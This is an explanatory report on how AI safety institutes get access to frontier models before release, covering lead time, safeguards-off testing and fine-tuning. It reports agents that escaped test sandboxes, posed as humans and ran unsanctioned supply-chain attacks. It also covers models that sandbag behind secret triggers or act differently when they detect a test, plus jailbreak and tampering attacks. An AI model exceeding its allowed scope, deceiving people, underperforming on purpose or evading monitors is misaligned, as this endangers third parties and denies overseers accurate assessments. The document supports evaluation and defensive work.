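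Public dates rarely show how long before a model's release the developer received an institute's findings. On 28 September 2026, AISI published findings about unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations. OpenAI had begun to release the model 25 days earlier, on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But AISI could have told OpenAI about the findings privately long before it published them. An annual report could give the median number of days between private findings and release without naming any model.

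By the last week before a launch, a company has probably briefed its first customers and revealed more about its plans to its competitors' investors than it would like. It can still delay the launch, but doing so has become expensive, and testers who arrive then are likely to be checking a decision the company has already made. Their findings may still help the government prepare or lead to a later fix, but they are much less likely to change whether and how the company releases the model.

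Access after release is also a poor substitute for earlier access because of restrictions on the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues point out that its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that usage limits may prevent testers from completing enough runs. Continued access after release is still a valuable addition, because other researchers can't repeat an experiment if the developer has withdrawn the version that the first team tested.

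### Unfinished models

The easiest way to give testers more lead time is to give them an earlier checkpoint, but the model may change before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that it can change significantly even within 20 business days. A developer that follows the Code's example may therefore give testers a model too different from the one people will use.

AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its cyber range. The earlier one completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. A government that saw only the earlier result might have planned for a model that seemed half as reliable at a long cyberattack as the later one.

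Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later checkpoint was better. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, which is a lot of computing for one comparison on a task this long.

This complicates AISI's idea of doing most of its testing on earlier proxy models, even if testers also briefly check the final one. A brief check would catch a collapse in the safeguards or a large jump in ability, but it could easily miss a moderate change, and several moderate changes in a row may add up to a large one.

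An institute should at least state which version it tested. AISI did so in November 2025, when it described the model it tested as a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. Readers therefore know that the results may not fully apply to the model Anthropic released.

### Staged launches

Many models no longer have a single release date, which makes lead time harder to calculate. A developer may let its own staff use a model for weeks, then give it to selected partners, then to paying customers and finally to everyone. A test may therefore come before the public release but after partners have started using the model.

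Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was "now" evaluating it, The Indian Express reported. In the same speech he said the government had been working to keep AISI's access to the most powerful models "before they are released", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

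Both statements can be true if "released" means available to the general public. But AISI was still testing Argon 12 days after the announcement. Narayan did not say when the tests began, so AISI may have started well before 30 September, or only that week. A table of models tested "before release" could include Argon in either case.

The right date to count from depends on the harm. The risk that amateurs will use a model to write malicious software rises most when anyone can sign up, so a test during a limited launch is still early enough. The risk that a hostile state will steal the model, or that an agent will attack other systems on its own initiative, begins as soon as the model exists and people start to use it.

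Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. If an institute received such a model two weeks before the announcement, it would have a lead time of 14 days by the public date, but it would be getting the model at least four weeks after internal use began.

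An institute could avoid the ambiguity by recording its first access against three dates: first internal use, first use by anyone outside the company, and general release. The June order in the United States already uses the second, since its 30 days come before a developer gives a covered model to other trusted partners. That date is probably the best single choice because outsiders can usually find out when the first customers received a model, while only the company can see when internal use began.

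### Risk before release

Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model could cause harm outside the company before its release. OpenAI disclosed in July that two experimental agents had exploited weaknesses in a test environment and retrieved test answers from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations. The Indian Express reported both disclosures in August, along with the incident at AISI.

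AISI's incident came from the cyber challenge that its staff ran 122 times. The agents used non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website. Narayan said the actions failed. AISI said it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

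These events complicate the case for longer access windows. If agents try something harmful in 8% of runs, a team that doubles its runs should expect twice as many attempts, so any gap in the barrier between the test and the internet becomes more dangerous. Longer access is still worthwhile, but only if the institute can contain the models it tests. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations.

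They also weaken the idea that danger begins at release. AISI now holds that risk arises during development, and on 12 October it published a post on the technical practices that developers most urgently need at that stage. Four days later NIST's centre, by then called CAISSI, and two other US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The practices advise developers to have independent evaluators assess their controls and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also advise that senior leaders be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run starts or resumes.

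The AI Security Institute had already suggested in 2024 that models be tested at intervals throughout their life, including the point in training when they first overtake the best existing models. Developers' own safety policies also provide for tests during training and both before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. New evidence emerged in 2026 that waiting for the finished model could be too late.

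This means a model can pass through its most dangerous period before an institute gets access to it. In that case, testing every model before public release would not protect against an accident in the developer's own laboratory. It would still help against misuse by customers, which is a large part of what the institutes were set up to prevent.

### Embedded evaluators

One response is to place outside evaluators inside the company, so they don't have to wait for a launch. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

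Evaluators with continuous access could start work when a dangerous ability first appeared in a checkpoint. They could fix their tests on one version and reuse them on the next, which would avoid much of the rush when a new model arrives a week before launch. They could also watch how employees used the model. Some of AISI's work already goes in this direction. Its Control Red Team looks for ways past the internal monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving agents, and it can do this without waiting for a launch.

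Internal audit is the nearest established model. Internal auditors examine a company's controls from within and report directly to its board. They are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which allows "more continuous assurance than most external mechanisms", according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). A company can also outsource this work, so an outsourced auditor and an embedded evaluator may differ mainly in whom they serve.

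Testers who spend every day with a company's engineers will understand its models far better than visiting testers do, but they may also come to share the company's assumptions, and they need its goodwill to stay. The Code of Practice requires external evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the developer's control. An embedded team could meet that standard if another body paid it and the company could not remove it for an unwelcome finding.

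Staffing would be a problem for the institutes. Ten people at each of five developers would take up about half of AISI's technical staff, and CAISI has far less money. The commitments refer to third-party evaluators, who could come from private organisations instead, but a government would then gain early warning only if the evaluators were allowed to share their findings with it.

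## Whether the safeguards were switched off

How much testers learn about a model's dangerous abilities depends on which safeguards the developer has switched off for them. If the model refused every test of those abilities, an evaluator could work inside the company for a year and still learn little about them. The number of models an institute has tested doesn't reflect this, because a model that refused most of the tests counts the same as one that attempted them all.

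### Capability and safeguards

Testers can examine a model's capabilities, or whether its safeguards would stop people from misusing it. A government needs to know the capabilities to prepare for new threats. The safeguard results matter most to the developer, which has to decide whether the product is ready.

Testers need two versions of a model: one to measure capability, with the safeguards off so that it attempts every task, and one to check the safeguards, with the same training, filters and settings as the public release. Even a small difference from the public release can spoil a safeguards check. In spring 2026 AISI's experts developed a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but they could not verify OpenAI's repair because of a configuration issue, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

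An institute needs a version with the safeguards off to tell how dangerous the model would be if they failed, and the public version to tell whether an ordinary customer could reach the abilities it has found. Some weaknesses also appear only in the finished product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, which had early access to ChatGPT Agent, later attacked the released version, partly for this reason.

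A small team probably couldn't answer both questions properly in the five or so working days that AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Versions without safeguards

People often call any version without its full safeguards "pre-mitigation", but the term covers at least three kinds of model.

| Version | What it lacks | What can still lower its score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Refusal training | Classifiers, if the developer leaves them on |
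| Model with classifiers disabled | Separate filters | The model's own refusals |
| Early checkpoint | Safeguards the developer hasn't added yet | Missing training that would have made it more capable |

A developer can disable classifiers fairly easily because they run separately from the model. Testers then get the same model as the public, with its own refusals intact.

A helpful-only model is harder to supply. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time. A finished model without refusals may therefore never have existed. The developer then has to make one for the test, and its abilities may differ slightly from those of the public model. Using an early checkpoint instead takes no extra work, but a low score may only mean that the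 model was unfinished.

Developers don't always make clear which version they tested. They usually publish their results in a system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the cards and reports for leading models of 2024 and found several gaps:

- Meta gave its conclusion about chemical and biological risks from Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which didn't say whether the safeguards were on. In its cyber tests "without guardrails", the models still refused some requests.
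- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for these risks but didn't say how often they refused. It reported no results with the safeguards on.
- Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. It said refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate.
- DeepSeek's card for its V3 model had no safety evaluation at all.

OpenAI did better with its o1 model, for which it compared versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also fairly clear. It says that the tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse) left out the classifiers that protect the public product, so readers know that the figures describe the model's own refusals and that the complete product should be harder to misuse.

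### How refusals lower a score

Take a model that can solve 60% of a set of cyber tasks but refuses 70% of requests. It attempts the other 30% and, if it refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, solves 60% of those:

0.60 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.18

Its score is 18%. Three very different models could get the same result:

| Model | Tasks it can solve | Requests it refuses | Score with safeguards | Score without safeguards |
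|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 18% | 60% |
| B | 18% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 18% | 90% |

Testers could try to correct for this by counting only the tasks the model attempted, which for model A gives the correct figure of 60% (18 ÷ 30). But a model probably refuses the most dangerous requests most often, so testers would learn little about those from its results on the less dangerous tasks it attempts. Depending on which requests it refused, model A could score anything from 0% to 30%.

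A government that relied on the 18% would be misled as soon as the safeguards stopped working. If a jailbreak cut model A's refusals from 70% to 10%, its score would rise to 54%. This is a realistic worry. In December 2025, the UK government's DSIT said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system AISI had tested. The safeguards had improved, though. AISI's experts needed several hours to find a general way round one model's safeguards, compared with minutes for the previous generation.

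If someone stole the model's weights (its trained parameters), they could run it without the classifiers and train away its refusals. Bowen and colleagues similarly trained Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models to be helpful-only. Refusals fell sharply, but scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions did not fall much, so the safeguards had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it.

Trusted users may also get a less restricted model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with tighter limits on riskier cyber help and required extra vetting for broader access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If model A refused only 20% of requests from vetted customers, it would score 48% for them and for anyone who took over one of their accounts.

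### The argument for reporting both results

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results with and without safeguards, because the right response depends on the combination:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Risk is minimal, and even publishing the weights is probably safe | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
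| **Dangerous ability found** | Release through the company's own servers may be safe if it guards the weights closely | The company needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They illustrated this with four models from 2024. No company gave them a version without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were harmless enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

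| Model | Chemistry score | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If a score above 60% were unacceptable, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe to offer through OpenAI's own servers. Evaluators would not have found this difference if they had tested only chemistry knowledge, nor the difference between o1 and Gemini if they had tested only refusals.

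The numbers are weak evidence about danger, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from helping someone make a weapon, and 39 requests are too few to rank the three models that usually refused. The verdicts also depend on the cut-off, and at 80% all four models would have passed on capability. But the example shows how much a single result can leave out. It also shows that an institute without a safeguards-off version can estimate a model's knowledge by asking harmless questions on the same subject. That wouldn't work for measuring an agent's ability to carry out a cyberattack, because the agent has to attempt one.

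One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous, it shouldn't matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer will probably use similar safeguards on its next model, which may be dangerous, so it should find out now whether they work. This is a good reason for developers to run both tests, but a less convincing one for an institute with a week of access, which might reasonably move on to another model once it has found no dangerous ability.

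More fundamentally, capability tests can miss abilities, so "no dangerous ability found" may be a false negative. Bowen and colleagues accept this and suggest treating every result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. If so, reliable refusals are still useful when a test finds nothing dangerous, because they protect against whatever the testers missed.

### What the institutes received

Bowen and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that governments and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other versions. They cited AISI's tests of four leading models in 2024 as an example. They wanted the law to require companies to give government institutes versions without safeguards.

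Developers now give the institutes versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, though no law requires it. NIST said in May 2026 that developers "frequently" reduce or remove safeguards for CAISI so that it can thoroughly evaluate risks to national security. This implies that CAISI's other evaluations were less thorough. NIST didn't say whether CAISI usually gets the public version as well.

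AISI has been more specific about its cyber tests. In its *Incident Report* on the July 2026 tests in which agents acted on the live internet, AISI said it routinely disabled developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most a model could do, and called this "common practice" in frontier evaluations. It did not say that the models lacked refusal training, so some may still have refused tasks they could have done.

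### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI also tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. AISI wanted to know whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, someone plants malicious code in software that the target will later install.

The test took place in a simulation with no internet connection. After the testers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, it proposed attacking targets outside the exercise, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. It then wrote malicious code for a third-party program and used false identities to get a simulated reviewer to accept it.

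Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The article doesn't give the number of runs, but the percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If that is right, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

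These rates reflect both ability and willingness, much as the 18% score reflects both ability and refusals. A model that tried to attack and failed would not count as having completed an attack, so GPT-5.5 may have been better behaved than Astra or just less skilled. But AISI found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, which suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole difference.

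The test also doesn't fit neatly under capability or safeguards, because nobody was trying to misuse the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats unauthorised action by a model as a separate danger from misuse, and the company's system card describes the model's training as the main protection against such action. The reports mention only the classifiers being off, so Astra probably still had that training during AISI's test.

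OpenAI had reached a more reassuring conclusion from its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may behave well in everyday coding and badly in a difficult hacking exercise. But a government that had seen only OpenAI's figures would have had little reason to expect what AISI found.

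AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed that the environment was simulated. AISI said that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block the behaviour it tested. Help Net Security doesn't report a rate with the classifiers on, so the published figures don't show how well the safeguards work.

### Unrealistic conditions

Developers object that testing models without safeguards makes their products look more dangerous than they are. OpenAI (2026) wrote in August that such tests measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". AISI says something similar about its own tests.

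The objection came up again in December, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards.

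The test differed from a real attack in more than its missing safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to get past a model's safeguards, break into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders.

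The result was still useful to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defence. The centre urged them to revisit their risk assessments but warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Defenders need to know what attackers may soon be able to do, and one company's safeguards won't protect them if another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

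OpenAI has a point about how the public will read these results, but the best remedy is to test the released version too. A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run cost a median of $168, so 12 more runs with the safeguards on would probably have cost around $2,000. Those runs would show whether the released version refuses a plain request to attack the network. Testing whether it resists someone trying to get around its safeguards would also take expert time, which is scarcer at a small institute than money for computing.

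### Leaks, misuse and accidents

Developers also worry about handing over a helpful-only model, which will help with almost anything. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to carry out a cyberattack, and that testers' notes on weaknesses in the classifiers would help criminals if leaked. They think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts, recording what testers do and having them sign non-disclosure agreements.

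These precautions seem adequate for switching off classifiers, which doesn't require the developer to create a new model. Charnock and colleagues class both disabled classifiers and helpful-only models as black-box access, in which testers see only the model's outputs, so the developer reveals little about its design. The security objection is stronger when a company has to build a helpful-only model for the institute, because this creates another dangerous model that could be stolen. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend strict security. If the company already has such a model for its own tests, giving the institute access through the company's servers adds much less risk.

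The July incident gave developers a better argument for caution. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. AISI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that might have blocked these actions. In response, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access.

AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began introducing live monitoring of its tests, but it kept testing with safeguards off. The simulated supply-chain attacks and Zero Energy both ran without internet access. Prioritizing isolation over safeguards seems right, because the agents could not have reached real people without a connection, whereas leaving the classifiers on would have defeated the purpose of the test. These precautions may not be enough for much longer, because AISI expects isolation and monitoring to become less reliable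 as models get better at escaping.

Live monitoring also raises the question of who should do it. A developer that supplies a model with its safeguards off has good reason to watch how testers use it, but AISI doesn't want developers to keep its test questions. AISI could do the monitoring itself and tell the developer only about dangerous behaviour, but a company whose own monitoring had caught an incident late might reasonably want more than that.

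## Whether testers could fine-tune the model or look inside it

Even with the safeguards off, testers usually judge a model by what it writes in reply to their prompts. They can underestimate the model if their prompts don't bring out one of its skills, or if it does poorly on purpose. In those cases, they may have to train the model further or examine its internal workings.

### Three depths of access

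Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels of depth. They draw on Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that outsiders can't audit a model rigorously if they can only prompt it.

| Depth | What testers can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | How the model arrived at an answer |
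| Grey-box | See the probabilities behind each answer and some internal values, and fine-tune the model on their own data | Most of the internal workings |
| White-box | See and change all the internal values, and design their own training methods | Nothing inside the model, but possibly how the developer built it |

Black-box testing can uncover dangerous answers. The New York Times watched AISI's experts use a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. But testers can't try every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so it may be able to give worse answers than any the testers find.

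Grey-box access lets testers make some measurements with far fewer attempts. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability before it picks one, and black-box testers see only the token it picks. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of picking a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, black-box testers would need about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. Testers who can see the probabilities could read that chance from a single attempt. This helps much less with a long cyberattack, because the model makes thousands of choices and testers see the probabilities only for the choices it faced in that attempt.

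With white-box access, testers can also see the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the model or the prompt would alter the answer. Testers can use gradients to search systematically for weaknesses. They can use activations to train a probe, a simple detector for patterns associated with, for example, deception.

### How fine-tuning brings out hidden knowledge

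Fine-tuning gives a model examples of a task, each with a good answer, and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more likely. Teaching a new skill this way usually takes many examples. If a handful are enough, the model probably had the skill already, and the training only changed when the model uses it.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on models they knew had once had dangerous knowledge. They started with Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which correctly answered 70% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove such knowledge and leave everything else intact. They then attacked 65 versions, including one ready-made model, using five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the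 model's parameters or activations.

The table gives the scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
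| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who tested the second model with prompts alone would have concluded that it knew little about hazardous biology. Tampering restored everything the original model knew. The same attacks barely raised the original model's score, so they were probably recovering old knowledge rather than teaching new facts. Fine-tuning was especially effective, although Che and colleagues used no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

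The method in the last row held up best, but it left the model barely able to write fluently, so nobody would want to release that model.

Che and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could help testers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody had invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Team members from AISI then tried a prompt attack that their co-authors could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. On the other five, AISI's prompts recovered more, so fine-tuning is a good way to get a cautious estimate of what a model can do, but it does not reliably show the most a model can do.

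All 65 models came from one fairly small model, and the attacks were scored only on multiple-choice questions. The results may not hold for a much larger model working as an agent.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, all based on open-weight ones, and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. A blue team had to work out which two.

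The red team made this difficult. Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, imitated a real but much weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the text describing its tools had the usual four-space indent; switching to two spaces restored its performance. The red team also gave some of the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

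In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of staff time and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune them. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Estimate before fine-tuning | Estimate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
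| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting misled the team because unrelated text in the prompt sometimes raised an honest model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

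The blue team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on one correct solution written by a stronger model, which raised its scores above the level the secret trigger produced. The official result for this phase was two right out of five, which is still worse than chance. Even that was generous, because the team gave Maple and Oak the same 49%, and one counted as right and the other as wrong under the rules.

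The same training would have exposed Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time to set it up for hacking tasks. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. An institute that gets fine-tuning access for only a few days could easily miss a model like Oak for the same reason.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because it also improved some honest models. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a hard science test, which kept the blue team suspicious. Oak's 35-point gain was much larger than the 13 points it had been hiding. This ambiguity hardly matters if an institute wants to know how dangerous a model could become if someone fine-tuned it, but a higher score isn't enough evidence to tell a minister that a model is deceiving its testers.

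### When fine-tuning finds nothing

A model may still have a dangerous skill even if fine-tuning fails to bring it out. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on one task did not reliably reveal sandbagging on another, and that training to stop refusals had no effect on either of their two sandbagging models. Testers therefore have to train on the skill the model is hiding, which they may not have thought to check.

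They also need a correct example to train on. The blue team could get one from a stronger model, but there may be no stronger model when an institute tests the newest one. A human expert would then have to write the example, which is feasible for a chemistry question, expensive for a cyberattack that takes an expert 20 hours, and impossible for a task no human can do.

Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to unlock than one that had learned to sandbag by itself. A model that understood what the testers were doing might even resist fine-tuning. Still, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach.

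### Editing the model's internal values

Testers with white-box access can also change a model's activations while it runs, without training it. One such method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the activations. Hofstätter and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning and prompting in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using models they had built to hide their abilities. Fine-tuning worked, and on programming tasks it was the only method that did, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Prompting worked on some other tasks, but activation steering failed.

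Le and colleagues think that steering failed because the push was of the wrong kind. At any point, a model's state is a long list of numbers, *h*. They compared states in which a model answered honestly with states in which it held back, and took the average difference as a direction, *v*. They then replaced the model's value along that direction with *t*, the value it had when it was honest:

new *h* = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *tv*

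The middle term removes the current value, and the last term adds the honest one. In one small model, the value was −28 when the model held back and 68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the value passed about 31 and then rose steeply. Setting the value to 0 therefore recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy, while setting it to 68 recovered at least 90%.

Across eleven models with hidden knowledge, this method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in multiple-choice scores, about as much as fine-tuning. Le and colleagues also tried it on three of the models that Hofstätter's team had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two but only 44% on the third.

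The edits failed against circuit-breaking, a defence that undid them by redirecting the model's internal activity each time it processed text. Fine-tuning did better against this type of defence, called representation rerouting, in the biology experiment. Le and colleagues also found that an edit that worked on a model trained to sandbag did not work on one instructed to fail.

The researchers mostly used the password that unlocked the model to find the honest value, but an institute testing a real model wouldn't have one. It might be able to use a few honest answers instead, though it would first have to know which answers were honest.

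### Models that recognise a test

Fine-tuning and prompting both become less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that this increasingly affects tests for deception, and that evaluators need white-box access to deal with it. Apollo would benefit from the access it asks for, but the argument seems sound, since repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time.

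White-box testers could look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it and run the test again. If the model then behaved worse, they would know not to trust the first result. Le and colleagues did something similar with a small model they had trained to give wrong answers whenever the prompt hinted at an evaluation. It scored 85% without a hint and 4% with one, even when the wording of the hint was new to it. Editing its activations recovered 99% of the difference. But the researchers knew which prompts contained a hint, and an institute can't be sure which of its prompts a model takes for a test.

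Internal signals can also mislead testers. In the AISI contest, the blue team's probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks. They also reacted to Baobab, an honest model, because the red team had trained it to overuse double negatives. The blue team noticed this but could not correct for it, so it mostly ignored the probes, including those that were right about Cedar.

Testers can instead read the model's written reasoning, which requires only black-box access. AISI learned this way that GPT-6 Astra suspected an automated reply in its simulated attack. Taylor and colleagues think this sort of basic monitoring would probably catch today's models if they sandbagged. For now, institutes should probably insist on seeing the reasoning first, but white-box access will matter more if models learn to act on a suspicion without writing it down.

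### What the institutes have received

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access on a closed model. Apollo was still arguing for such access in May. AISI and CAISI don't publish the full terms on which they test models, so either could have white-box access under a private arrangement.

Charnock and colleagues report that companies have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, but don't name an institute that has done so with an unreleased closed model. In the deepest access they describe for AISI and CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes several versions of their safeguard classifiers and showed them the scores the classifiers assigned. AISI has wanted fine-tuning access since at least 2024, so it would presumably use it if a developer offered.

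AISI has the skills, as its staff took part in both the biology experiment and the sandbagging contest, but they did that work on open-weight models. If they can't use the same methods on closed models before release, they lack their most reliable way to find hidden abilities, and counting the models tested won't reveal this gap.

Fine-tuning access matters most when other people will be able to fine-tune the model too. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the weights after release. Even so, Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report any tampering attacks in its safety tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive such attacks, notes that cheap training methods have made tampering easier. A developer that plans to publish its weights also has little reason to refuse an institute an early copy,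 since theft would only expose weights that will soon be public.

The case for letting testers fine-tune is nearly as strong for closed models that customers can fine-tune through a paid service, as Microsoft has allowed with GPT-4o. An institute that tests only the standard version misses what customers could turn it into. For a closed model that nobody outside the company can train, fine-tuning still helps testers find hidden abilities and estimate what a thief could do with the weights.

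### What developers tell the testers

Testers with full access to a model's internals may still not know what the developer trained it on. Charnock and colleagues treat information as a separate kind of access and describe four types: the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and the design of the safeguards.

A model's low score on questions about viruses is believable if the developer removed virology papers from the training data. But if the data included thousands of them, the testers should suspect that they haven't brought out what the model knows, and spend their time trying to do so. Knowing roughly what the developer left out would be enough to decide whether to keep trying. As of January 2026, no leading company appeared to have told outside evaluators much more than that about its training data, according to Charnock and colleagues.

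Testers who have the right model may still understate the risk if they don't know what standing instructions, tools and scaffolding it will be deployed with.

Developers can share their own test results in more or less detail. OpenAI confirmed to METR that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The confirmation took little effort and revealed no secrets, but it would not help if both had missed the same ability. A full report with transcripts would let the testers check how hard the developer had tried to find the model's abilities.

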